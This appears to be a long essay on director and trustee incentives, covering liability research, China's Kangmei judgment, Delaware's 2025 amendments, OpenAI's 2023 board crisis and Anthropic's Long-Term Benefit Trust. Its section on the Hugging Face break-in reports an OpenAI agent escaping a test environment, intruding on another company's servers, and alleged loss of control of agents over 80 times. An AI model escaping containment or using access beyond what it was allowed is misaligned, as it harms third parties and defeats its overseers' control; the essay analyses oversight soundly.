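Companies often argue that without protection from liability, good people would refuse to serve as directors. Masulis, Shen and Zou used the 1999 ruling to test this. They matched each affected company with one in the same industry that had similar size, performance and lawsuit risk. Their final sample had 242 affected companies and 273 others that had recruited independent directors both before and after the ruling, with up to 2,312 recruits in total.

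The researchers scored each recruit by giving one point for each of ten qualities. Five concerned experience, such as being a senior executive or having a post at a large listed company, and the other five concerned degrees and professional expertise. The researchers separated newcomers, who were not directors or senior executives of any public company, from recruits who already faced the risk of class actions elsewhere. The table shows how much each group contributed to the change in the average score.

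| Recruits | Affected companies | Matched companies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | +0.160 | +0.018 | 0.142 |
| Already exposed to lawsuits | −0.083 | −0.108 | 0.025 |
| All | +0.077 | −0.090 | 0.167 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from newcomers, as one would expect if the ruling had reassured people who had been afraid to join a public board. The evidence from this simple comparison is weak, and the difference for all recruits could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for differences between companies and years, the researchers estimated that the newcomers' score rose by about 28 percent of its average. The effect was larger at companies that faced more lawsuits or had fewer potential directors living nearby.

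This result is harder to interpret because the newcomer score counted every experienced recruit as zero, so the average would also rise if companies recruited more newcomers of the same quality as before. That would still suggest that more people were willing to serve, but not that better candidates were. Degrees and senior posts also don't show whether a director asks hard questions. Companies with better-qualified newcomers became more profitable, but only where large investors were watching them closely.

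Masulis and colleagues examined 1,461 voluntary departures and found little sign that liability protection made better-qualified directors more likely to stay. Sitting directors already know the company and have accepted the risk, so a change in the odds of a lawsuit may matter less to them than to recruits. An earlier version of the research, *Director Liability Protection and the Quality of Outside Directors*, studied the universal demand laws instead. It also found that recruits had more experience after the laws passed, and found limited evidence that fewer directors left voluntarily.

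### The Kangmei judgment

Directors' liability rose most sharply in China. On November 12, 2021, in the country's first securities class action judgment, a court in Guangzhou awarded investors 2.46 billion yuan ($385 million) for a huge accounting fraud at the drug maker Kangmei Pharmaceutical. According to Mak and Loo (2021), the court held that the people who controlled Kangmei, several executives and a partner at its auditor were liable for the full amount.

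The court also held five independent directors liable for part of the losses because they had signed off on the false reports. Each was liable for more than 100 million yuan ($15.7 million), according to Caixin's *Time to Overhaul the Independent Director System* (2021). That was at least 4 percent of the total. Because the liability was joint, investors could collect up to that amount from a director if those behind the fraud did not pay.

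Jiang and his colleagues found average pay of about $6,840 a year for 2004 to 2012. At that rate, $15.7 million is nearly 2,300 years' pay, and at three times that rate it is still more than 700 years' pay. Shine's *High liability vs low benefit* notes that independent directors own no shares in the company, so the judgment threatened them with ruin for failing to stop a fraud from which they could not profit as shareholders.

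The directors may have paid little or nothing in the end. More than 52,000 investors received their money in cash under Kangmei's own reorganization plan, according to Caixin's *Kangmei Investors Collect $364 Million in First Class-Action Judgment* (2022). But long before the payout, other directors had to decide whether to stay on their boards, knowing only what the court had ordered.

Caixin's *Kangmei Verdict Spurs Wave of Independent Directors to Quit* (2021) counted about a dozen companies that had lost outside directors within eight days of the judgment. Two days later the count was at least 20, according to Fortune's *A Chinese court fined five independent directors hundreds of millions of dollars* (2021). China had more than 4,000 listed companies. If these had 12,000 independent directors and 3 percent resigned early in an ordinary year, about ten would resign in any ten days. Resignations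 therefore probably rose after the judgment, but only a tiny share of directors left.

Replacing them was harder than one would infer from the numbers. *Outside Directors of Chinese Firms Are Getting Hard to Find* (Liao 2021) reported a recruiter's view that the risks now outweighed the pay. The companies that most needed a vigilant director were presumably also those where the job looked most dangerous and was therefore hardest to fill. Directors who quit early to protect their reputations create the same problem.

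Ding and co-authors found that other penalties in China made some directors object more often, and Yang and co-authors found that such penalties led others to resign. Tougher enforcement may therefore make the directors who stay more willing to object, but also drive away some who would have objected. Masulis and colleagues cite a study in which independent directors in India also resigned after the country exposed them to personal liability.

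Holding independent directors liable may also do little to deter the people who organize a fraud. *Corporate Scandals and Law Reforms in China* (2026) describes how the Kangmei case led to reforms of the independent director system, but argues that the Chinese market still cannot adequately deter fraud by controlling shareholders. Major shareholders nominate most candidates for independent seats, so they can choose people unlikely to challenge them.

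### Delaware's 2025 amendments

While China was making directors more liable, Delaware gave them more protection by amending section 144 of its corporate law in March 2025. The section covers transactions in which a director, officer or controlling shareholder has a conflict of interest. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) says that many people saw the amendments as an effort to win back companies considering leaving the state after recent court decisions.

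Suppose a company wants to buy a building from its chairman. Under the amended law, a court cannot award damages or block the purchase if directors with no interest in the deal approve it in good faith and without gross negligence, knowing the important facts about the chairman's conflict of interest. An informed vote of the other shareholders can also provide this protection, which lawyers call a safe harbor. The rules differ somewhat if the building belongs to a controlling shareholder.

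The amendments also make it harder to show that a director has a conflict. If a listed company's board finds that a director meets the stock exchange's independence rules, judges must presume that she has no conflict in any transaction she is not a party to. A shareholder can overcome this presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" about a material interest or relationship.

Shareholders argued that SB 21 unconstitutionally took power from the Court of Chancery and abolished existing claims. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments in February 2026, as Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* explains.

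In June 2026 a Chancery judge applied the new presumption to Fidelity National Financial, a title insurance company. Its founder and chairman, William Foley, had asked for $60 million in stock. Two committees of outside directors approved $50 million, paid over three years. In a separate decision, the compensation committee gave each outside director a special $100,000 stock grant and a $20,000 increase in the annual cash fee. A shareholder sued over both decisions.

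To challenge Foley's grant on the company's behalf, the shareholder needed to cast doubt on six of the eleven directors. He accepted that five were independent of Foley. Three others sat on boards of companies linked to Foley and owned small stakes alongside him in sports teams, including the Vegas Golden Knights. Will (2026), in *Ayers v. Foley*, found these ties insufficient and dismissed the claims about Foley's grant. But the directors could not use the presumption to defend their own pay. The judge allowed a claim for breach of duty against the directors who had approved that pay, and a claim to recover excessive pay against all the directors the shareholder had sued, to continue.

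The amendments may not have changed the result, because the judge thought the shareholder's arguments about the sports teams would have failed even under the older standard. The company moved its legal home to Nevada the day after he sued.

A second case, in August, concerned the sweetener company Whole Earth Brands. Its chief executive had secretly sent confidential information to his father's investment firm, and another of his father's companies then bid for Whole Earth. The board cut off the chief executive's access but later restored some of it. The directors approved a price of $4.875 a share, although their adviser's main estimate had a midpoint of $7.80. In *Dodiya v. Franklin*, Will (2026) found it reasonably conceivable that the board had been grossly negligent, so the safe harbor was not available at that stage. She still dismissed the claims against five of the seven directors,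 because the company's charter excused them from damages for gross negligence and the shareholder had not alleged that they acted in bad faith. Debevoise's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Significant Ruling on Amended Section 144* (2026) called the facts "egregious" and the protections "robust".

In December the court dismissed a suit over the sale of the software company Zuora. InvestmentNews' *Delaware court tosses stockholder challenge to Silver Lake's Zuora deal* (2026) explains that the company had followed an older procedure, which required approval from both an independent committee and most of the unaffiliated shareholders. The judge held that following this procedure means there was no breach of duty, while the new safe harbor only removes the penalty for a breach. The older procedure therefore better protects outsiders accused of helping directors breach their duties.

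In these three cases, older rules provided much of the directors' protection. The amendments may have a larger effect by discouraging shareholders from suing, but lawsuits that are never filed do not appear in court rulings.

It is too early to measure any effect on how directors behave, because false accounts often take years to come to light and some recent rulings still apply the old law. Foley & Lardner's *Guilbeau v. Footprint Int'l Holdco, Inc* (2026) describes one suit that the amendments did not cover because it was already pending. The usual method, difference-in-differences, will also be hard to use, since most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware and the natural comparison group is changing too. An updated version of *Nevada v. Delaware* (2024) describes how Nevada responded with even stronger protection for controlling shareholders, and warns that competition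 with Texas and other states could start a race to the bottom. If oversight worsened everywhere at once, a difference-in-differences study could find no effect.

The amendments are a poor test of whether liability makes directors watch for danger, because they mainly concern conflicts of interest and leave in place the duty to oversee the company's central risks.

### Care and willingness to serve

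Higher liability does not necessarily improve oversight. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Litigation Risk and the Independent Director Labor Market* (2019) describes a study in which an increase in directors' litigation risk lowered the value of their companies, although some of the companies improved the membership of their compensation committees. Since earlier studies had found that less liability also lowered value, the researchers suggested that the best level lies somewhere in between. The findings on universal demand laws fit this less well, because some researchers found that value rose when lawsuits became harder to bring. The best level probably depends on the type of lawsuit and on the other checks on managers.

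It also depends on what directors earn. A director who cares only about money would refuse a post if the yearly chance of liability multiplied by the amount were greater than her fee. The table shows the highest chance she would accept, ignoring the value of her time and assuming she could pay the full amount.

| Director | Yearly pay | Possible liability | Highest acceptable chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
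| Chinese independent director | $6,840 | $15.7 million | 1 in 2,300 |
| S&P 500 director | $336,352 | $15.7 million | 1 in 47 |
| Either, with liability capped at two years' pay | Any | Twice her pay | 1 in 2 |

Few people could pay $15.7 million. A director with $500,000 in savings cannot lose more than that, so raising her possible liability from $1 million to $15.7 million gives her no further financial reason to be careful, though it might still frighten her away from serving. In a survey by the American Association of Bank Directors, which represents people with an interest in the answer, about a quarter of the banks that responded said fear of liability had led someone to refuse or give up a board or loan committee seat in the past five years.

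Capping liability at two years' pay, as Japan allows, would keep a director's risk in proportion to the fee. But directors with small fees would then have little money at stake and unpaid directors none, so their cap would have to be a modest fixed sum.

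## What overseers at OpenAI and Anthropic have faced

OpenAI and Anthropic have both relied on overseers who own no stock in them. In 2023 three such directors helped dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, and two of them lost their seats within days. Anthropic's trustees have had no comparable public dispute with its managers, but in 2026 one trustee left to become an executive at the company.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

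In 2023 a nonprofit with a six-member board controlled OpenAI's business. Three members worked for the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Under OpenAI's policy, independent directors held no equity. Altman held none directly either, so equity does not neatly separate the two sides in the dispute that followed.

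On November 17, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), but they gave no examples.

The outside directors had no shares to lose if the company collapsed, while employees and investors had a great deal at stake. Many employees held interests in OpenAI's future profits, and a planned sale would soon have let them cash in some of these at a valuation of about $86 billion. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. Nearly all of the 770 employees threatened to leave, according to Fortune (2026), and Altman was back within days.

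The threat of a lawsuit also pushed the directors to back down. Reuters reported that some investors were considering legal action against the board. Toner later told The Wall Street Journal that a company lawyer had warned the directors they could be in breach of their duties if OpenAI collapsed. She disagreed, on the grounds that the board's duty was to the nonprofit's mission, not to the investors. Whether or not the lawyer was right, fear of liability in this case favored preserving the company, which does not always protect the public.

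Sutskever was the only one of the four who publicly changed sides. He signed the employees' letter and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. He was also the only one with a job and a financial stake at OpenAI, so his reversal is what one would expect if equity makes directors protect a company's value. But he had also helped found the company and was about to lose most of his colleagues, which might have changed his mind even without a financial stake.

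### What it cost the directors

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board under the deal that brought Altman back. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

Losing a seat on OpenAI's board did not end anyone's career. Toner kept her post at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and later led it on an interim basis. In 2024 she and McCauley argued in The Economist that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves. Sutskever left OpenAI that May and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, an AI company that raised $1 billion within months.

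Toner's main career was in policy research, where people who disagreed with the dismissal had little power over her next job. A director who hoped for more seats at technology companies would have had more to fear, since their founders and investors had just seen her help remove a popular chief executive. The directors' largest loss was their power over OpenAI. The prospect of losing it would deter only a director who wanted to keep it, and she might put off a confrontation until she was sure of winning, much as directors do in Warther's model.

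People still disagree about why the board acted. Fortune writes that safety concerns were reportedly part of the reason. A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board blamed a breakdown in trust and found that the decision was not caused by concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. The episode is therefore better evidence about whether directors without equity can make a dismissal last than about whether they notice danger.

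The OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman shows that directors without equity will sometimes act against management even at serious harm to themselves, which many economists would not have expected of people with so little to gain. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but it had not secured the support of the people whose cooperation the company needed, and it had no way to keep the employees.

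### OpenAI's present boards

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation kept about 26 percent of OpenAI Group and the power to appoint and remove its directors.

At the end of 2025 Taylor chaired the Foundation's board. The other members were Altman, D'Angelo, the physician Sue Desmond-Hellmann, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, the retired general Paul Nakasone, the investor Adebayo Ogunlesi and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. All of them except Kolter, including Taylor, also sat on the company's board. Kolter could attend the company's board meetings as an observer, and he chaired the Foundation's safety and security committee, which can halt the release of a model.

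Because the two boards overlap so much, the Foundation's directors would mostly be judging their own decisions if they reviewed the company board's work. Kolter was the exception, because he could object to a release without having voted for the business plan that depended on it. OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding questions of safety and security.

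As a privately held company, OpenAI does not have to publish its directors' pay and shareholdings each year, as listed companies must. If OpenAI Group paid its directors partly in stock, as most large companies do, those who sit on both boards would gain personally when the company grew and would no longer fit the 2023 description of independent directors without equity.

Even a Foundation director who owns no equity has some reason to care about the company's value. The Foundation's stake in OpenAI is by far its largest asset and pays for its charitable work. If the company were worth $500 billion, a safety delay that cut its value by 2 percent would cost the Foundation about $2.6 billion. A conscientious director might think of the research and grants this money could have funded. Her motive would be unselfish, but it would discourage the delay just as owning stock would.

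### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its AI agents, a system that carries out tasks on its own, had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta alleges OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

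The complaint also alleges that OpenAI officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company obstructed the investigation (Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

In both accounts the defendant is OpenAI itself, and neither mentions a director who lost a seat or paid anything. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up the profits they generated. Shareholders would bear that cost. If the Foundation still owns about 26 percent of OpenAI, it would bear about $26 million of every $100 million the company gave up, and a director without stock would bear none of it.

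Bonta has unusual power over OpenAI's leaders because he also supervises charities in California and negotiated the terms of the company's restructuring. But he based this suit on laws about business practices and public nuisance, under which the main question is what the company did. A claim against directors for poor oversight would depend on what they knew. Suing the company is easier and can also produce a court order that changes how OpenAI tests its models, but directors learn little from it about what they themselves risk.

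Shareholders could still sue the directors of OpenAI Group for failing in their oversight duty. The 80 alleged incidents would support such a suit only if the board had received reports and consciously done nothing, or if nobody had arranged for such reports to reach it.

Since July, the directors can no longer say that nobody warned them. If a similar escape happened in 2027 and the board minutes showed no discussion of the first, shareholders would have a much stronger case. The break-in therefore gives directors a reason to ask about containment and record the answers. But four months is too short to conclude that they will face no penalty.

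### The trust and the board it elects

Anthropic's overseers without equity sit outside the board, in its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust holds a single Class T share, which carries no right to profits but lets it elect and remove a majority of the company's seven directors. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the share has no expiry date. The seven co-founders hold another special share, Class F, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. Investors who buy ordinary Class A shares can therefore be outvoted on all these matters, even if they all agree.

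Anthropic set out this structure in the registration statement it filed on October 26, 2026. Its shares began trading on November 19, and Stokel-Walker described the same division of power that day. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

Anthropic's board had one vacancy shortly before the listing. In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) worked out who had elected each director.

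| Director | Main role | Elected by |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | Common shareholders |
| Daniela Amodei | President of Anthropic and chair of the board | Common shareholders |
| Yasmin Razavi | Partner at the investment firm Spark Capital | Preferred shareholders |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | The trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors | The trust |
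| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | The trust |
| Vacant since May 2026 | | The trust |

The trust had the right to choose four of the seven directors, but only three of its choices were on the board, half of the six then serving. According to loops, the charter at that time let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trustees could have gained a majority by filling the empty seat. Either a careful search or the weak personal incentive that an unpaid or modestly paid overseer may have to hurry could explain the five-month delay.

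KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Liddell and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee. The committee's existence would help protect the directors against an oversight claim. Both men made their reputations in other industries, and Narasimhan still runs Novartis, one of the world's largest drug companies. By Fama and Jensen's reasoning, any harm a disaster at Anthropic did to his standing at Novartis could matter far more to him than his director's fee.

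### Who has money at stake

The co-founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg. The shares sold for $83 in the offering and opened at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed the next day at $88.91 (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). That drop from the opening price cut the value of 240 million shares by about $5.4 billion. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, but the remaining 20 percent would still have lost more than $1 billion.

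When the economist Ben Bernanke joined Anthropic's trustees in July 2026, the company said that trustees hold no equity, do not share in its profits and are paid only for their time and service. It did not say how much. Their pay therefore doesn't depend on how well the company does or how well they oversee it.

That promise covers the trustees but not the directors they elect, so trustees without equity could elect directors who have it. If the company paid Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan like average directors in the S&P 500, each would receive nearly $200,000 in stock a year. This would be trivial to a billionaire such as Hastings, but it could matter to a less wealthy director.

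The listing also exposed directors to claims under section 11 of the Securities Act. If a serious error in the registration statement cost investors a quarter of the $81.3 billion they paid, and a jury assigned one careless outside director a thousandth of the blame, she would owe about $20 million.

She would be unlikely to pay it while Anthropic was solvent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that the company had $131 billion on hand before the listing, and Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion more from the offering and a simultaneous private sale. But Mowshowitz also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If demand for AI collapsed, those commitments could cause the company to fail, and its directors would then face the conditions in which outside directors have occasionally paid.

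Section 11 applies to directors and not to the trustees who elect them, although investors might argue that the trustees control the company. The trust agreement determines how far Anthropic excuses its trustees from other claims or reimburses them. According to loops, the agreement was not public in early October 2026, but the company might release it as part of the listing. Delaware law would allow the agreement to excuse almost everything except malicious or self-serving wrongdoing.

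### Who can overrule the trustees

In 2023 Anthropic said that a large enough supermajority of its shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues, who designed the trust, called this "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees' actions. The required supermajority was to grow as the trust gained power, because by then the company would have more experience with the arrangement and its technology would be more dangerous.

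Some earlier reports put the threshold for overruling the trustees at 85 percent. Its effect after the listing would depend on whether the company counts votes or shares. If it counts votes, the founders' 50.1 percent gives them a veto, but they would need about 70 percent of the remaining votes to reach the threshold. If it counts shares, other investors could in principle reach it without the founders, who own only about a tenth of the company. Those investors would need about 94 percent of the shares the founders do not own, including those of strategic partners such as Amazon and Google.

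loops found no such override in the company's charter before the listing. The charter allowed the conversion of the trust's special stock into ordinary shares, but only if the trust agreed. loops inferred that the override must be in the unpublished trust agreement. If so, the 2023 statements and the charter are consistent, but reading the charter alone would make the trustees seem more secure than they are.

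The 2026 filing describes a different check, which applies to the "designated" seat held by one of the trust's four directors. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice for this seat, or the trust's decision to remove that director without alleging misconduct. If the committee refuses, the company's employees vote on the decision.

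One seat can decide the outcome. Suppose the trustees want to delay a dangerous model, and all seven directors oppose the delay. The trustees can replace three of their four directors with people who favor it, but they need a fourth vote for a majority, and the founders can elect the other three directors. If the committee objects to replacing the trustees' fourth director, the designated director, and the employees agree with the committee, the trustees lose by four votes to three.

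This is probably what Mowshowitz means when he writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, sits on the nominating committee, which can challenge the trust. She can sit on it because Anthropic used an exemption from the usual requirement that such committees be independent. The company qualifies for the exemption because the trust controls a majority of the board.

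Employees may vote differently from investors. Some joined Anthropic because they were worried about AI, and they may know more than the trustees about whether a model is dangerous. But many also own stock, and they would be voting on whether to delay their own company's product. In this one case, Anthropic's employees could defeat their overseers by voting, while OpenAI's employees could do so only by threatening to leave.

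### Enforcement of the trust

Anthropic and large groups of its long-standing shareholders can sue to enforce its Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questioned how much power the trust has and pointed out that nobody can assess the shareholder override without knowing its thresholds.

Enforcement by these parties would also give trustees who fear litigation a reason to do too little. If the trustees removed three directors to stop a profitable release, the company and its investors would have good reason to sue them. They would have almost no reason to sue if the trustees ignored a danger and the company made money, at least until the danger caused a loss. People outside the company who might be harmed cannot sue on the trust's behalf.

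Accounts also differ on what the trustees can stop. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. In 2023, Anthropic described a narrower power, the right to receive notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company. loops gives two examples from the charter, transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. To stop such an action after receiving notice, the trustees would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and a fast transaction might leave them little time.

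### Terms, successors and careers

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and now elect their successors in consultation with the company.

A one-year term lets the trustees drop an inactive colleague quickly, but a trustee who annoys the others can also lose her place within months. When the trust has four members, she depends on the goodwill of three people. She has reason to ask hard questions if they value them, but to keep quiet if they prefer harmony. The company has no vote, but the trustees consult it about candidates, so it can influence which of these the group comes to value.

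By October 2026 the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was the only one of the first five trustees still serving. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had left in 2024 to work for the US government's AI Safety Institute. Shah's three fellow trustees were Bernanke, the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. One seat was empty.

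These trustees have different amounts to gain or lose from the post. Bernanke led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis and has a Nobel Prize, so another role will hardly change what people think of his ability. In Holmström's model, he therefore has almost no career incentive to work hard as a trustee, but he also has very little to fear from disagreeing with a company. Shah and Fontaine run organizations that depend on the confidence of donors and governments, so a public failure could hurt them more. Their full-time jobs also leave them less time to prevent one.

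The empty seat had belonged to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. According to Kahn, he left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. He had joined the trust when two of the original trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, left. When Anthropic announced his appointment to the trust, it noted that trustees have no financial stake in the company.

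Nothing public suggests that the prospect of a job affected Cuéllar's work as a trustee. His move matters for other trustees' incentives because they now know the company might hire them too. A rule against owning stock does not cover the pay, and perhaps the stock, that a trustee might receive in a later job at the company.

Even an unlikely job can outweigh a small fixed fee. In an invented example, a trustee is paid $50,000 a year and thinks she has a 10 percent chance of an executive post at the company. The post would pay her $1 million a year more than her other options for three years, so the prospect is worth $300,000 to her. If opposing the managers on an important question would halve her chance, it would cost her $150,000 on average, or three years' fees.

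Anthropic's managers also see far more of a trustee's work than other employers do. They know what she asked and whether she gave way, while outsiders know little more than that she held the post. In a career concerns model, a person works hardest to impress those who can observe her, so a trustee's conduct would affect her prospects at Anthropic more than anywhere else. Levit and Malenko found the same danger on company boards, where directors defer more to managers who fill the posts those directors want.

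Hiring a former trustee could also be useful, because he already understands the trust's concerns and may be able to raise them with other executives every day, which a part-time trustee cannot do. And some trustees don't want such a job. A retired central banker in his seventies is much less likely to want one than a mid-career policy expert. But career concerns also give people with no further ambitions the weakest reason to work hard.

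### The designers' reasons and the critics' doubts

Anthropic justified the trust by pointing to the harm that AI could do to the general public. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over price and terms, but the public cannot, and public benefit status does not make directors accountable to the public. The trust's designers therefore wanted most of the board to be chosen by someone who would hold directors to the company's public purpose.

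Anthropic did not expect the trustees to intervene in ordinary business. It said the trust could, for example, make sure the company's leaders had reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, even if this meant not being first to market. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said it was not yet ready to recommend it to others. It kept the shareholder override because new institutions rarely work as intended the first time.

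This argument explains well why trustees should not own stock, but it explains much less well what will make them diligent. Anthropic relied mainly on selection, and said it looked for thoughtfulness, strong character and an understanding of AI's risks. Weak incentives do little harm if good character is enough, but otherwise little else would make a passive trustee work harder.

Mowshowitz argues that the trust still looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The trust's membership in October 2026 partly supports his point. The trustees' expertise covered global health, economics, national security and physics, whereas the first group had included Christiano, who founded an organization devoted to AI alignment. But a trust that chooses directors may need judgment about people and institutions more than technical knowledge, and the trustees can consult specialists.

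In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) asks whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. The trustees would not lose money, but the people they depend on would. The trustees get most of their information from the company, and the directors they elect have to keep working with its managers.

Other critics think overseers like these have too much freedom. Fortune compares OpenAI's old structure with the ice cream brand Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board could take political positions that its owner, Unilever, had to accept. After one dispute over these positions, several American states sold almost $1 billion of pension holdings. The legal scholar Jesse Fried told Fortune that the brand's directors were free to harm Unilever as much as they liked and were hard to remove.

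Fried's objection and the doubts about the trust's power lead to opposite reforms. The shareholder override and the employee vote address Fried's objection by limiting the damage misguided trustees could do, but each also makes it harder for trustees with good judgment to stop a profitable mistake. Anthropic has so far given more weight to the danger of misguided trustees for one board seat than for the other three.

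### Two cases with many differences

OpenAI's directors in 2023 had no equity, but they also acted suddenly, explained little and faced employees who were about to sell their shares. Any of these could account for their defeat. They might have lost even with large shareholdings, and they might have won without equity if they had prepared the staff and found a successor people trusted.

Anthropic's trust differs from OpenAI's board in its legal form and its relationship with the founders, and its trustees do not sit on the company's board. If the trust works better than OpenAI's board did, nobody will be able to tell which of these differences was responsible. Comparing many similar organizations, as Hansmann and Thomsen did with foundation-owned companies, can begin to separate such causes.

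The trust's quiet record is also hard to interpret, because outsiders can't tell trustees who persuade managers in private from trustees who never object. Shah and his colleagues could show which they are by publishing how often they have advised against a decision and what the company did next, perhaps after a delay to protect sensitive details.

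## Whether weak incentives suit people who weigh catastrophic AI risk

Anthropic's trustees own no stock in the company, would probably never have to pay damages, and in some cases have little use for another job. It isn't obvious that stronger incentives would make the public safer. An overseer with a lot of money at stake may want a dangerous model released, while one with nothing at stake may not try to find out that it is dangerous, or may be unwilling to make enemies by stopping it.

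### What stock rewards

Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose no more than they invested. If a company does more damage than it can pay for, its victims generally cannot collect the rest from its owners. Suppose a company worth $500 billion is considering a release that has a 99 percent chance of adding $50 billion to its value. The release also has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that would destroy the company and do $5 trillion of damage to other people, who would receive no compensation.

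| Expected effect | On shareholders | On everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Success | +$49.5 billion | +$49.5 billion |
| Loss of the company | −$5 billion | −$5 billion |
| Damage to other people | None | −$50 billion |
| Total | +$44.5 billion | −$5.5 billion |

A director with $5 million of the stock would expect to gain $445,000 from this release, although it would leave the world worse off. She would lose all $5 million in the disaster, which gives her some reason to avoid it. But at a 1 percent chance, that is an expected loss of only $50,000, compared with an expected gain of $495,000 from success. The example leaves out customers' gains, which could make the release worthwhile, but her stock would push her toward approving it either way.

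### Rewards for what people can measure

Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may focus on the basic skills the tests cover and neglect curiosity and writing. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave her students the answers to a state test to improve her rating. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, mention this case and work out when an employer does better to pay a fixed wage with no performance incentives.

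Their reasoning applies to directors too. Suppose a director will happily give a company 250 hours a year for a fixed fee, and will divide them as the company asks. Some hours should go to commercial plans, whose results appear in revenue, and some to safety, where nobody can measure how well she did. An hour of either takes her the same effort. If the company adds even a small bonus for revenue, she does best to spend every hour on commercial plans. If the rest of her work is worthless without some attention to safety, the best contract is a fixed fee with no bonus, however easy revenue is to measure.

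The conclusion is weaker if doing one kind of work helps with the other. A director who reads sales forecasts closely may notice that a planned release date leaves no time for testing. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, rewarding the measurable work makes more sense when doing it makes the other work easier.

They also found that an employer with two workers should give the easily measured tasks to one and the rest to the other, and offer the first stronger rewards for results. Anthropic's arrangement looks much like this. Its founders, who include its top executives, hold large amounts of stock, while its trustees' pay does not depend on profit.

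But a fixed fee only removes a distraction. The director in the example was already willing to work 250 hours, and a fixed fee will not persuade a trustee who is willing to work only 20 to do more. A trustee also has no employer to tell her how to divide her time. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call such overseers "agents without principals" and argue that a company cannot give them financial incentives to pursue their mission, because benefiting humanity is too open-ended a goal.

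Attempts to pay executives for social results support this view. According to a review on the legal website Jotwell, the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita and his colleague Lucian Bebchuk have noted that it is still hard to use pay schemes to advance social or environmental goals. A bonus for "safety" would have to depend on something countable, such as the number of reported incidents, and executives could reduce that number most easily by reporting fewer incidents.

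### The comparison with judges

Courts are a familiar example of giving important decisions to people with no stake in them. An American federal judge may not hear a case if she owns even one share in a company that is a party to it. She normally keeps her post for life, and nobody can cut her salary. People who lose in her court cannot sue her for damages over a ruling, even if they believe she acted out of spite.

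Judges have these protections because a judge with something to lose might favor whichever side could hurt her more. A trustee has the same problem, since the company and its investors can sue her or damage her career, while most of the people a dangerous model might harm don't know who she is.

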